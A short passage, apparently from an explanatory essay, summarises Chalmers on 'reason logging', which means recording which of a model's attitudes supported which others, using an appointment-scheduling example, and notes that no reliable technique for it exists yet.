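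A better log would also record which attitudes supported which others, which Chalmers calls reason logging. For the appointment, it would have to show whether the model chose Thursday because it expected the results on Wednesday, or had already chosen when it wrote the date. Chalmers writes that no broad and reliable technique for logging attitudes exists yet, and expects the work to take decades.
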